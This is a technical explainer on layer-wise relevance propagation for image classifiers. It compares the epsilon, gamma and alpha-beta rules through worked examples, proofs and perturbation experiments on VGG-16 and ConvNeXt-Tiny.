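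These fractions multiply along a path. In VGG-16, a path from a pixel to the output crosses 15 hidden neurons and the output neuron. If each of the 16 neurons passes on 90%, about 19% gets through all of them.

How much the epsilon rule damps a neuron depends only on the neuron's pre-activation, so contributions of 6 and −5.9, which nearly cancel, lead to the same damping as contributions of 0.1 and 0.

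Because the damping is uneven, ε can change the order of the pixels. In the worked network, LRP-0 ranks x1 above x3, with relevances of 5 and 4. The hidden neurons h1 and h2 have pre-activations of 1 and 2, so ε damps h1 more. This reduces x1's relevance more than x3's, because x1 receives positive relevance only through h1 and negative relevance through h2, while x3 receives positive relevance through both. At ε = 2 the two inputs tie at 0.5, and above that x3 ranks higher.

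The effect of ε depends on the size of the pre-activations. Multiplying the weights into h1 by 9 and dividing the weight from h1 to the output by 9 does not change the network's output for any input, its gradient or its LRP-0 map. But h1 now has a pre-activation of 9, so with ε = 1 it keeps 90% of its relevance instead of 50%, and the epsilon map changes from (1.17, −2.17, 1.08) to (2.37, −3.37, 1.68).

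*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 in every layer of a network whose inputs are the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection. It calls this value relatively large and the redistribution smoother, though the scores still resemble those of Gradient×Input. Montavon ties ε to the typical pre-activation in a layer, which makes the map independent of the layer's overall scale but only partly corrects for a change in a single neuron. A study that uses a fixed ε could avoid the ambiguity by reporting how much of the logit ε absorbed.

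### Why the maps are noisy

The neuron with contributions of 6 and −5.9 outputs only 0.1, so it has little effect on the score. Under LRP-0, however, its inputs receive 6 and −5.9 times its factor c, and the cancellation between them does not reduce these amounts. The neuron can therefore leave strong red and blue marks on the map. A deep classifier has many neurons, and neighbouring pixels reach them through different weights, so these marks overlap in an irregular pattern. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) found that half of the relevance in LRP-0 maps for VGG-16 is negative and that the sign alternates from pixel to pixel. They also prove what happens to the map when a neuron switches on.

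As long as no ReLU switches on or off and no max-pooling winner changes, the score is a linear function of the pixels and its gradient is constant. When a neuron v switches on, the score changes smoothly but the gradient jumps. Gibaru and Nyiri show that the relevance of input i then jumps by

Δ_i = x_i · (∂z_v/∂x_i) · c_v

In words, this is the product of the input's value, its effect on the neuron's pre-activation, and the neuron's effect on the logit. The size of the jump depends on the contributions that offset each other at v, not on how much the image changed to switch the neuron on. The jumps sum to zero over all inputs and biases, so they can't be detected from the total relevance.

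The jump can be large, as the worked network shows. If x1 falls from 1 to 0.5, the contributions to h1 are 1, −2 and 1, which sum to zero. The LRP-0 map is about (−0.5, −2, 1) when x1 is slightly below 0.5 and h1 is off, and about (2.5, −8, 4) when x1 is slightly above 0.5. The output is about −1.5 in both cases. A tiny change in the input therefore turns x1 from evidence against the class into evidence for it, because h1 switches on, even though its output is still almost zero.

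A positive ε removes this kind of jump, because the fraction z / (z + ε) starts from zero when the neuron switches on. The relevance still rises steeply. It reaches half the height of the original jump when z equals ε, and with ε = 0.01 this happens after x1 has risen by only 0.005. To smooth the map noticeably, ε has to be comparable to typical pre-activations, and then it absorbs much of the score.

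Gibaru and Nyiri tested the sensitivity of the maps by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. For comparison, one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise moved the logit by a median of 0.000005. It switched 176 of VGG-16's 13.6 million ReLU neurons and changed the winner in 2,785 max-pooling patches. They measured how far each map moved by adding up the absolute changes over the pixels:

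| Rule | Median change in the map |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.5% |
| α1β0 | 0.06% |
| α2β1 | 0.073% |
| Alpha-beta with weights that depend on each neuron's activation | 0.11% |

A change of 1.5% would be hard to see, but it is 14 to 25 times as large as the changes under the other rules. The result agrees with the theorem but doesn't show that the ReLU switches caused the difference. Far more max-pooling winners changed than ReLU neurons, and Gibaru and Nyiri prove that a change of winner can make the map jump under any rule. For example, if the output is the larger of two inputs and both are close to 1, all the relevance moves from one input to the other when their order flips. The test didn't include the epsilon rule with a positive ε, so it doesn't measure how much ε helps in practice.

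### Where the equality fails

Many newer classifiers use neither ReLU nor max-pooling. Gibaru and Nyiri computed attribution maps for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022, on 200 photographs. The rank correlation between LRP-0 and Gradient×Input was 0.12, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the pixels identically. Gibaru and Nyiri trace the difference to two parts of the network.

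The first is the GELU activation function. By the general result of Ancona and colleagues, LRP-0 uses the ratio GELU(z)/z, which always lies between 0 and 1, where Gradient×Input uses the derivative. At z = 1 the gap is modest, with a ratio of 0.84 and a derivative of 1.08. At z = −1, however, the ratio is 0.16 and the derivative is −0.08, because GELU is decreasing there. A path through this neuron therefore has opposite signs in the two maps.

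The second is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a group of values and divides them by their standard deviation. Gibaru and Nyiri hold the standard deviation constant during the LRP pass, but the gradient includes the effect of the values on the standard deviation. Doubling every value that enters a layer normalisation leaves its output almost unchanged, so the products of each value and its gradient add up to nearly zero. With the standard deviation held constant, however, LRP-0 passes back all the relevance except the bias share.

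When Gibaru and Nyiri blurred patches of the photographs in the order each map ranked them, the LRP-0 order predicted the effect on the classifier better than the Gradient×Input order did, so the failure of the equality is not necessarily a defect of LRP-0. But a study of such a network can no longer use the proof to interpret an LRP-0 map, and the result may depend on how the software treats normalisation.

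### What the sign says about changing a pixel

On a ReLU network with LRP-0 in every layer, a pixel's relevance tells exactly how much the logit changes when the pixel's colour values move slightly toward zero. If a pixel has a relevance of 2, moving its three colour values 1% of the way toward zero lowers the logit by 0.02, provided that no neuron switches on or off. The same holds for a region, whose relevance is the sum over its pixels. With the usual preprocessing, zero stands for an average colour, so fading a patch slightly toward that colour lowers the score if the patch is red in the attribution map and raises it if the patch is blue.

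Brightening a pixel shown in red on the map does not necessarily raise the score. A black pixel has negative values after preprocessing, so if its relevance in a colour channel is positive, its gradient there is negative, and brightening it in that channel would lower the score.

LRP-0 predicts the effects of larger changes less reliably. In the worked network, it overstates the effect of removing x1 because h1 switches off before x1 reaches zero. Ancona and colleagues call Gradient×Input and the epsilon rule "global" methods, meaning that they estimate a feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero, whereas "local" methods describe the response to a tiny change. That description is accurate for a linear model, but in a ReLU network the slope in the LRP-0 map is still local, and multiplying it by the pixel value only extends it in a straight line to zero.

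They also prove that no method in the family they study can fix this. The relevances in every possible set of pixels can add up to the effect of removing that set only if the network behaves like a linear model. To test how close the methods come in practice, they removed 100 random sets of pixels of each size from about a thousand images per dataset, and correlated the summed relevance with the fall in the score. On small networks the correlation was close to 1 for some set sizes, which they take as evidence that images contain negative evidence and that signed maps can show it correctly. On Inception V3, a much larger classifier of photographs, the methods often got the sign wrong.

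If a patch of background is blue in an LRP-0 map of a large ReLU classifier, fading the patch slightly would therefore raise the score. Removing it entirely may have a different effect, which has to be tested. With a positive ε, even the claim about slight fading is only approximate, because the rule damps some paths more than others. Where positive and negative paths nearly balance, this uneven damping can change a pixel's sign.

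## What is proved about the gamma and alpha-beta rules

Proofs about the epsilon rule connect its maps to the gradient of the class score. The gamma and alpha-beta rules have no such connection because they change the balance between positive and negative contributions at every neuron. Bach and colleagues chose the alpha-beta rule because it conserves relevance, but many other rules do too. Researchers have since tried to derive the alpha-beta rule from more basic principles, but the best-known attempt covers only the α1β0 case.

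### Deep Taylor decomposition

That attempt is deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) set out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value and slope at a reference point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

A reference point where f is zero is called a root point. At a root point, the sum accounts for the whole score, and each term can serve as the relevance of one input. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out, so that only the building's pixels differ and receive relevance.

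Searching for such an image is slow in a deep network and may fail. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one neuron at a time. While a ReLU neuron is active, its activation is a linear function of its inputs, so the expansion is exact. The neuron has many root points, since many combinations of inputs bring its activation down to zero. To choose one, they start from the actual inputs and move in a straight line, in some direction v, until the neuron switches off. Substituting that point into the expansion gives

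R_i←j = (v_i w_ij / Σ_k v_k w_kj) · R_j

The direction therefore determines the rule. The neuron h1 from the worked network has inputs of 1, 2 and 1, weights of 2, −1 and 1, and an activation of 1. If its relevance is also 1, three directions give these results:

| What changes on the way to the root point | Root point | Relevance of x1, x2, x3 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs shrink in proportion | (0, 0, 0) | 2, −2, 1 | LRP-0 |
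| Only inputs with positive weights shrink | (0.67, 2, 0.67) | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | α1β0 |
| Inputs move along the weights, the shortest route | (0.67, 2.17, 0.83) | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | w² |

All three are correct expansions of the same neuron, and in each case the relevances add up to 1. But x2, which lowers the activation, gets negative, zero or positive relevance depending on the root point. Its relevance is positive under the w² rule because x2 is lower in the actual input than at the root point, which raises the activation relative to the root point. Under α1β0, x2 has the same value at both points, so its relevance is zero. This zero results from the choice of root point and does not measure how much x2 matters to the neuron.

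Montavon and colleagues choose the α1β0 root point to meet two requirements. First, the layer below should be able to output the root point, which rules out negative activations after a ReLU. This can exclude the w² rule but not LRP-0, whose root point is zero. Second, every relevance must be zero or positive, which excludes LRP-0. They acknowledge that this second requirement amounts to assuming the model contains no contradictory evidence. An α1β0 map without any blue therefore can't show that there was no evidence against the class, because the derivation assumes there is none.

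α1β0 is not the only rule that satisfies both conservation and positivity. Montavon and colleagues point out that a map giving every pixel the same relevance also satisfies both, as does one giving all the relevance to the first pixel.

The same construction works for α2β1 only in some cases. For h1, it gives the root point (0.33, 1, 0.33). For a neuron with contributions of 100 and −1, the root point would need the first input to be −0.98 times its actual value and the second to be −98 times. Both values are negative, so a ReLU layer can't output them. For a neuron without a bias, this problem arises whenever the positive contributions total more than twice the size of the negative ones.

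Montavon and colleagues also compared the derived rules with the older ones on two image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet. The deep Taylor maps looked similar on both. The older rules gave sharper maps with less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, but the best setting depended on the network. The α2β1 setting worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse maps on GoogleNet. Montavon and colleagues left the reason for the sharper maps to future work.

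### The step from one neuron to a deep network

In a deep network, a hidden neuron's relevance depends on the layers above as well as on its activation. Montavon and colleagues write it as the activation times a positive factor, R_j = a_j c_j, and treat c_j as constant while the inputs move to the root point. They can then repeat the single-neuron calculation unchanged, layer by layer. This shortcut requires α1β0 in every layer except the first. The theory also requires all biases to be zero or negative. CaffeNet and GoogleNet have positive biases, which Montavon and colleagues treat as extra neurons that can receive relevance.

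The factor can be far from constant. In the worked network, α1β0 gives h1 all the relevance of the output, so h1's relevance and the output are both 1. Between the input and the root point (0.67, 2, 0.67), h1 falls from 1 to 0 while h2 stays at 2, and the output falls from 1 to −2. The derivation assumes that h1's relevance falls to zero at the root point, but the output it represents reaches zero earlier and is negative by then.

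Sixt and Landgraf (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that working layer by layer does not widen the choice of root points. A valid root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, meaning that the two are connected by a path along which the gradient does not change. Deep networks can have an enormous number of these regions, most of them tiny, so a root point such as the photograph without the building will usually not be valid.

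The decomposition depends on how the root points respond to small changes in the input. If they stay fixed, it reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and its root point. With a root point of zero, this is Gradient×Input, whose noise was one of the reasons for developing the method. If the root points move with the input, the formula for the next layer down includes their rate of movement. The theory doesn't limit that rate, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any map.

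The root points of α1β0 depend on the input. If x1 rises from 1 to 2, the root point for h1 changes from (0.67, 2, 0.67) to (0.8, 2, 0.4). The rule is therefore not equivalent to Gradient×Input, but the theory gives no reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the root points satisfy the theory's condition that each has the same gradient as the input. They built a network of three ReLU layers with ten neurons each, gave it random weights and non-positive biases, and computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs. Under the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points met the condition. None of the four rules tested, which included LRP-0 and α1β0, reached 100%. Some root points even gave the same network output as the input, so moving from the input to those points could not explain the output.

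The network was small and untrained, so these percentages are weak evidence about VGG-16. Sixt and Landgraf needed only one counterexample to show that the rules do not guarantee valid root points, and they expect worse results in deeper networks because those have more regions. Their result removes an argument for trusting α1β0 maps, but it does not show that the maps are bad. They trace that argument to several papers, including a 2022 overview that counted the theory among LRP's main advantages.

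### From LRP-0 to α1β0 as γ grows

The gamma rule has a simpler theoretical link to α1β0. Dividing its numerator and denominator by γ gives

(z_ij / γ + z_ij⁺) / Σ_k (z_kj / γ + z_kj⁺)

As γ grows, the terms divided by γ vanish, leaving z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺, which is α1β0.

It is also possible to work out how far a given γ moves the rule from LRP-0 toward α1β0. Let P be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and N the absolute sum of its negative ones. For each unit of relevance, the gamma rule gives the negative contributions a total of −N / ((1 + γ)P − N), and the positive ones receive the rest. Like LRP-0, it therefore acts as an alpha-beta rule in which β differs from neuron to neuron:

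β = N / ((1 + γ)P − N)

For the neuron with contributions of 6 and −2, β is 0.5 under LRP-0, 0.36 at γ = 0.25, 0.2 at γ = 1 and 0.003 at γ = 100. In an active ReLU neuron without a bias, N is smaller than P, so β is always below 1/γ. With γ = 1, the gamma rule therefore always gives negative contributions less weight than α2β1 does. With γ = 0.25, it can give them almost four times as much weight as α2β1 does. For a neuron with contributions of 6 and −5.9, β is 59 under LRP-0 and still 3.7 at γ = 0.25.

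In the worked network, the map changes as follows:

| γ | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 5.00 | −8.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.54 | −3.49 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.30 | −1.15 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.73 | −0.11 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.34 |
| Limit (α1β0) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

The relevance of x2 stays negative at every value of γ, but at γ = 100 it is about 60 times smaller in magnitude than that of x1, so it would look blank on a red and blue colour scale. Published studies use very different values of γ. Montavon's tutorial sets it to 0.25 in some layers of VGG-16, which keeps much of the negative relevance. Binder and colleagues use 100 and 1,000 on other classifiers of photographs, which gives something close to α1β0.

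### How large the relevances can become

Under α2β1, a neuron that receives 1 unit of relevance can pass on +2 and −1. The sum is still 1, but the absolute values add up to 3. In the next layer down, the +2 can become +4 and −2, and the −1 can become −2 and +1. The positive relevance is then 5 and the negative is −4, for an absolute total of 9. Each layer can multiply the absolute total by up to α + β, which equals 1 + 2β. Across the 16 weight layers of VGG-16, α2β1 could in principle increase it from 1 to about 43 million.

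This worst case occurs only if messages of opposite sign never reach the same neuron, where they would cancel. In the example network some do, so the absolute relevances of the three inputs add up to 7.67 instead of 9.

Binder and colleagues prove limits of this kind. Starting from a relevance of 1 and going down t layers, the positive relevances add up to at most

2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t

and the negative ones to no less than

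−2^(t−1) · β · (1 + β)^(t−1)

Under α1β0, every relevance lies between 0 and 1. Under α2β1 with two layers, the proved limits are 8 and −4, while the true extremes are 5 and −4. The proof, which Binder and colleagues give in the supplement to the 2026 conference version, rounds up at every layer, so the limit exceeds the true maximum by more as the network gets deeper. After 16 layers, the limit on positive relevance is 2.1 billion, about 100 times the true maximum.

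These limits do not depend on the weights. The limit for the gradient multiplies the weight norms of all the layers (a norm measures the overall size of a layer's weights), so large weights make it large. The alpha-beta limit does not depend on the weights because the fractions in the rule's formula always lie between 0 and 1. LRP-0 has no such limit because its denominator can be close to zero while its contributions are large.

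In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight leaves each input's share of the logit unchanged under both LRP-0 and the alpha-beta rule. Unlike LRP-0, the alpha-beta rule sums positive and negative contributions in separate denominators, so they can't cancel there.

Binder and colleagues want these limits so they can study the average of maps made from many altered copies of one image, for example with different colours or added noise. The narrower the range of possible relevance values, the fewer copies are needed for a stable average. Under α1β0 the range is 1, and their formula requires about 18,400 copies to keep the average for one pixel within 0.01 of its long-run value with 95% probability. That allowed error is still much larger than the relevance of an average pixel in a 224 by 224 image, which is 0.00002 of the total. For α2β1 in a network of 16 layers the range is 3.2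 billion, and the required number of copies is too large to be practical.

Their experiments are more informative about practice. For each of 1,000 photographs, they averaged the maps over two separate sets of altered copies and measured the distance between the averages. On ResNet-50, with 25 noisy copies in each set, the median distance was 69 times as large for sensitivity analysis as for α2β1, and 447 times as large as for α1β0. When they rescaled the averaged maps to the same overall size, the ratios dropped to 1.0 for α2β1 and 2.2 for α1β0. Most of the original difference therefore came from the size of the numbers in the maps, and only α1β0 was clearly more stable in this comparison. With 100 copies, α2β1 also had a small advantage (a ratio of 1.3).

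### The condition on γ

The limits for the gamma rule hold only under an extra condition. Binder and colleagues require γ to be greater than 1 and large enough that, at every neuron with any positive contributions,

N < √γ · P

With γ = 100, the negative contributions can therefore be up to ten times as large as the positive ones. The condition keeps the denominator, (1 + γ)P − N, well above zero.

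An active ReLU neuron without a bias always meets this condition, but one with a large positive bias may not. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 1 and −5 and a bias of 6, so its pre-activation is 2. Binder and colleagues' version of the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, so the denominator is 5 − 5 = 0 when γ = 4 and 101 − 5 = 96 when γ = 100. The same can happen at hidden neurons in networks that do not use the ReLU.

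When the condition holds, the limits for the gamma rule contain no weights either. But how large γ has to be depends on the weights and activations, so Binder and colleagues describe the result as not fully independent of the weights. They did not check the condition in their experiments, so the theorem may not apply to some of the gamma maps they measured.

### Where conservation fails

The alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only at neurons that have both positive and negative contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri note that the literature usually leaves this assumption unstated. Without negative contributions, a neuron passes on α times the relevance it received unless the software corrects for this. In one of their examples, a neuron with contributions of 2, 1 and 1 has a relevance of 12 and passes on 24 under α2β1. The relevances of the inputs, including biases, then add up to 18, although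 the output is 6.

Such neurons occur in ordinary networks. For example, an average-pooling layer that follows a ReLU has only positive contributions, so α2β1 would double the relevance at every active neuron in it.

Conversely, a neuron with only negative contributions passes on −β times the relevance it received, so α2β1 reverses the sign of the total and α1β0 passes on nothing. If the bias counts as a contribution, this can't happen at an active ReLU neuron, whose contributions must sum to a positive number, but it can happen in newer networks whose hidden values take both signs.

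Gibaru and Nyiri measured how much relevance α1β0 loses in ConvNeXt-Tiny, using 200 photographs. This network has skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. When both values were negative, α1β0 had no positive contribution to send relevance to, so the relevance was lost. The median loss was 45% of the class score. If a study reported each region's share of the score from a map with this loss, the shares would add up to only 55%.

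They propose a correction in which a neuron whose contributions all have the same sign splits its relevance among them in proportion to their size, whatever α and β are. In the example above, the relevance of 12 splits into 6, 3 and 3. With this correction, α1β0 and α2β1 both conserve the score on ConvNeXt-Tiny if the bias share is counted.

The correction does not limit the growth of absolute relevance. Under the corrected α2β1, total absolute relevance on ConvNeXt-Tiny rose to a median of 21 times the score. Since the signed sum still equals the score, there are about 11 units of positive relevance and 10 of negative for every unit of score. One region of the image can then hold several times the score, and an error of about 10% in either total would be as large as the score.

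In VGG-16, by contrast, the corrected α2β1 rule on average assigned 32% of the score to biases, and 20% of the absolute relevance in the pixel maps was negative. These averages imply that the absolute relevance over the pixels was about 1.1 times the score, far below the theoretical 43 million. The bias share was 16% under α1β0 and 92% under LRP-0. So even when a rule conserves relevance exactly, the pixels may hold most of the score or very little of it.

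Gibaru and Nyiri prove that an α1β0 map does not jump when a single ReLU neuron switches on, unlike an LRP-0 map. The corrected α2β1 map does not jump either, except when a one-signed neuron receives its first contribution of the opposite sign and so loses its special treatment. For example, suppose a neuron has a single contribution of 5 and a relevance of 1, all of which goes to that input. If another input begins to contribute −0.001, the first input's relevance jumps to 2 and the second input receives −1.

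### Two derivations from 2026

Two papers from 2026 derive the whole alpha-beta family without root points, so Sixt and Landgraf's objections to root points do not apply to these derivations.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game in which two players move through the network from the output toward the pixels. At each active neuron, the path continues to either the positive or the negative contributions, and if it takes the negative side, the turn passes to the opponent. The player whose turn it is then chooses which input neuron to visit. Larger contributions bring a larger payoff, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the player also earns a bonus for keeping the choice random. A temperature τ sets the size of the bonus.

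In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. At τ = 1, the best strategy is to choose each input with a probability proportional to its contribution. The positive contributions of h1 are 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, the same fractions as in the alpha-beta formula. The relevance of a neuron is the logit times the difference between how often the two players hold the turn there, with α and β weighting the paths. The theorem covers ReLU networks and every setting of α and β.

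For α1β0 the opponent never plays, and the game becomes a random walk from the output to the pixels. If no relevance goes to biases, a pixel's relevance is the logit times the probability that the walk ends there. Excitation Backprop, published in 2018, is this special case. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that deep Taylor decomposition had left the general alpha-beta rule as an open problem, which the game resolves.

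However, the game does not determine α, β or the temperature τ, and different choices give different rules from the same game. If τ were 0.5 at h1, the probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.2, and as τ approached zero, all the relevance would go to the largest contribution. Gradients come from a second game with different moves, so the framework also provides no ranking between the alpha-beta rule and Gradient×Input.

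Gibaru and Nyiri instead treat relevance as a flow through the network. The flow must equal the logit at the output, and each hidden neuron must pass on exactly what it receives. Among all such flows, they look for the one whose split at each neuron is closest to a given reference, using relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. They prove that there is exactly one solution:

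R_i←j = (ρ_ij / Σ_k ρ_kj) · R_j

where ρ_ij is the reference value for the connection from neuron i to neuron j. If the reference is the signed contributions, the solution is LRP-0. If it is the positive contributions alone, the solution is α1β0. Weighting the two signs by α and −β, after dividing each by its own total, gives the alpha-beta rule. The theorem applies to other references too: contributions with the positive ones multiplied by 1 + γ give the gamma rule. The epsilon rule is not a solution, because it does not conserve relevance.

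The minimum entropy in this problem is always zero, because a flow can always match the reference proportions exactly. The optimisation therefore returns whatever split the analyst chose as the reference. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem does not determine a canonical reference or guarantee that the resulting map is faithful to the network.

These theorems show that LRP-0 and the alpha-beta rules belong to one family, and they make each member's assumptions explicit. The entropy theorem also shows exactly where the ordinary alpha-beta rule stops conserving relevance and how to restore conservation. Neither theorem can establish whether a blue patch in an α2β1 map or a blank one in an α1β0 map is the better account of the network.

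The same theorem allows more than one rule. Gibaru and Nyiri derive another that weights positive and negative contributions by the neuron's activation relative to the highest activation in its layer. A neuron at a tenth of the maximum sends 10% of its relevance to the inputs that raised its activation and 90% to the inputs that lowered it, all with the same sign. This rule conserves relevance and solves the entropy problem as exactly as α1β0 does, so only experiments can show whether its maps are more or less useful.

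## Experiments that alter the pixels a map ranks highest

If a map ranks an image's pixels correctly, altering the highest-ranked ones should lower the class score quickly, while altering the lowest-ranked ones should leave it nearly unchanged or even raise it. Perturbation tests check this on many images and summarize the result as a single number, so researchers can compare rules. The result depends heavily on how a study alters the pixels, and two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the epsilon rule on the same network.

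### How a perturbation test works

A typical test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into square patches and add up the relevance in each one.
2. Replace the patch that has the highest total with something uninformative, such as a blurred copy, and record the class score.
3. Continue with the next-highest patch until none is left. The recorded scores form the most-relevant-first curve, which should fall steeply.
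4. Restore the image and go through the patches again from the lowest total to the highest. This gives the least-relevant-first curve, which should stay high for as long as possible.

The area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) is the area under the least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve. A higher ABPC is better. A random pixel order should score about zero, because its two curves are the same on average.

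The small network worked by hand earlier can serve as an example if we treat each input as a patch and replace removed patches with zero. Most of the rules ranked its inputs in the order x1, x3, x2, but the α2β1 rule put x3 above x1.

| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Most rules, most relevant first (x1, x3, x2) | 1, −1, −2, 0 | −0.83 |
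| Most rules, least relevant first (x2, x3, x1) | 1, 9, 5, 0 | 4.83 |
| α2β1, most relevant first (x3, x1, x2) | 1, −3, −2, 0 | −1.50 |
| α2β1, least relevant first (x2, x1, x3) | 1, 9, 3, 0 | 4.17 |

Both rankings have an ABPC of 5.67, so all seven maps tie. LRP-0 gave x2 a relevance of −8 and α1β0 gave it zero, but the test uses relevance only to rank the inputs, and x2 comes last either way. The two rankings tie by coincidence. α2β1 scores better on the most-relevant-first curve alone, and the other rules score better on the least-relevant-first curve alone.

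The analyst also has to choose the patch size and what to fill the patches with. Removing single pixels leaves thousands of scattered dots, while removing large patches takes out whole parts of an object. Blurring removes texture but keeps the rough colours. Filling with an average colour removes both, and random noise adds detail that was not in the photograph.

### An early comparison of epsilon and alpha-beta

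Bach and colleagues introduced the test by flipping single pixels in images with only two pixel values. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to patches of colour photographs. They used 5,040 images each from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. They divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and filled the 100 most relevant regions, one after another, with random pixel values. They repeated this ten times per image to average out the randomness.

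Their score was the average drop along the most-relevant-first curve,

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k (f(x_0) − f(x_k))

where x_k is the image after k removals, k runs from 0 to L, and L is 100. They then averaged over all the images, so a higher AOPC means that the map found regions the classifier depended on.

The epsilon rule did slightly better than α2β1. Both did better than sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal backward through the network without dividing up the score. Samek and colleagues used the settings from the original LRP paper without tuning them, and expected the two rules to perform about equally once tuned.

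This is weak evidence for preferring the epsilon rule. The study used ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, which differ by a factor of 10,000 and can behave like two separate rules. The 100 regions covered only 15.7% of each image, so the test rarely altered regions with negative relevance, which come last in the order.

### LRP-0 and alpha-beta on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri ran both curves on VGG-16 with 200 photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blurred the patches in order of their summed relevance for the predicted class. Their α2β1 rule includes the correction for neurons whose contributions all have the same sign.

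| Rule | Negative share of the map | Bias share | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 50% | 92% | 0.053 |
| α1β0 | 0% | 16% | 0.431 |
| α2β1, corrected | 20% | 32% | 0.431 |
| Alpha-beta with activation-dependent weights | 0% | 10% | 0.419 |
| Sinkhorn relevance propagation | 0% | 9% | 0.329 |
| Random order | – | – | −0.001 |

LRP-0 scored only slightly above a random order, and its score was about an eighth of that of either alpha-beta rule. The two alpha-beta rules had indistinguishable scores, with an average difference on the same photograph of 0.000 ± 0.003.

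LRP-0 scores low largely because relevance is summed over each patch. Its relevance alternates in sign from pixel to pixel, so most of it cancels within the 256 pixels of a patch. For example, if half the pixels in one patch have a relevance of 1 and the other half −0.98, the total is 2.56. If half the pixels in a second patch have 0.10 and the other half −0.05, the total is 6.4. The second patch ranks higher, although the first holds 13 times as much relevance in absolute terms. The order of the patches therefore depends on the small amounts left after cancellation. Under α1β0 nothing can cancel, and under α2β1 only a fifth of the relevance is negative, so the totals still reflect where the relevance is concentrated.

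LRP-0 is the same as Gradient×Input on VGG-16 here, so the cancelled totals still give the effect of fading a patch very slightly toward the average colour. Blurring a patch completely is a much larger change, and it moves the pixels toward the surrounding colours instead. An ABPC of 0.053 therefore shows that on VGG-16 the effect of a slight fade poorly predicts the effect of removing the patch.

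A low share of negative relevance is not enough for a high score either. Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which Gibaru and Nyiri introduce in the same paper, adjusts the flow of relevance in all layers together to keep it close to the contributions of the forward pass. Its maps have no negative relevance and the smallest bias share in the table, but they follow edges and textures, and their ABPC is about a quarter lower than that of α1β0.

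The gap between LRP-0 and α1β0 also depends on the network. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, with the same photographs, LRP-0 and the corrected α1β0 both scored 0.216. Gradient×Input, which no longer matches LRP-0 on that network, scored 0.063. The rule with activation-dependent weights scored highest, at 0.249, although it had scored slightly below α1β0 on VGG-16.

Gibaru and Nyiri also ran the reverse test, keeping only the 10% of pixels with the largest absolute relevance on a blurred background. Of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, ConvNeXt-Tiny still recognised the correct class in 47% with the activation-dependent rule and 41% with α1β0. Scaling the activations differently raised the 47% to 53%. The activation-dependent rule is therefore a reasonable choice for ConvNeXt-Tiny, but these data show no advantage on VGG-16.

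### The conflict over the epsilon rule

*Playing the Network Backward* reports a perturbation test on VGG-16 that favoured the epsilon rule, in a comparison that also included α2β1. On its face this contradicts the poor result for LRP-0, which is the epsilon rule with ε = 0. The two experiments used the same kind of network trained on the same image collection, but they differed in almost every other respect:

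| | Gibaru and Nyiri | *Playing the Network Backward* |
|---|---|---|
| Value of ε | 0 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Unit of removal | Patches of 16 by 16 pixels | Single pixels, about 523 per step |
| Order | Signed total of each patch | Absolute relevance of each pixel |
| Fill | Blurred copy | Average colour |
| Curves | Most and least relevant first | Most relevant first only |
| Part of the curve | Whole image | First 5% and first 20% |

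A search on 50 images tested seven values of ε between 0.01 and 2, and selected 0.5 for matching the outlines of objects and 1 for the perturbation tests. The scores below come from 565 other images and are areas under the most-relevant-first curve, measured in logits, so lower is better. The last column is a separate test, Selectivity, that removes patches of 39 by 39 pixels until the whole image is gone.

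| Rule | Pixels, first 5% | Pixels, first 20% | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon (ε = 0.5) | 12.63 | 8.61 | 5.69 |
| Epsilon (ε = 1) | 12.43 | 8.17 | 5.49 |
| Composite with γ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5 | 14.83 | 10.07 | 5.01 |
| Gamma-plus-epsilon in every layer (γ = 0.1, ε = 0.25) | 12.66 | 7.89 | 5.08 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 14.47 | 10.96 | 6.47 |

The epsilon rule's lead is narrower than the summary of the paper suggests. The rule clearly outperforms the composite, which applies gamma in the convolutional layers and epsilon in the fully connected ones. Compared with gamma-plus-epsilon in every layer, it is slightly ahead over the first 5% of pixels and slightly behind over the first 20%.

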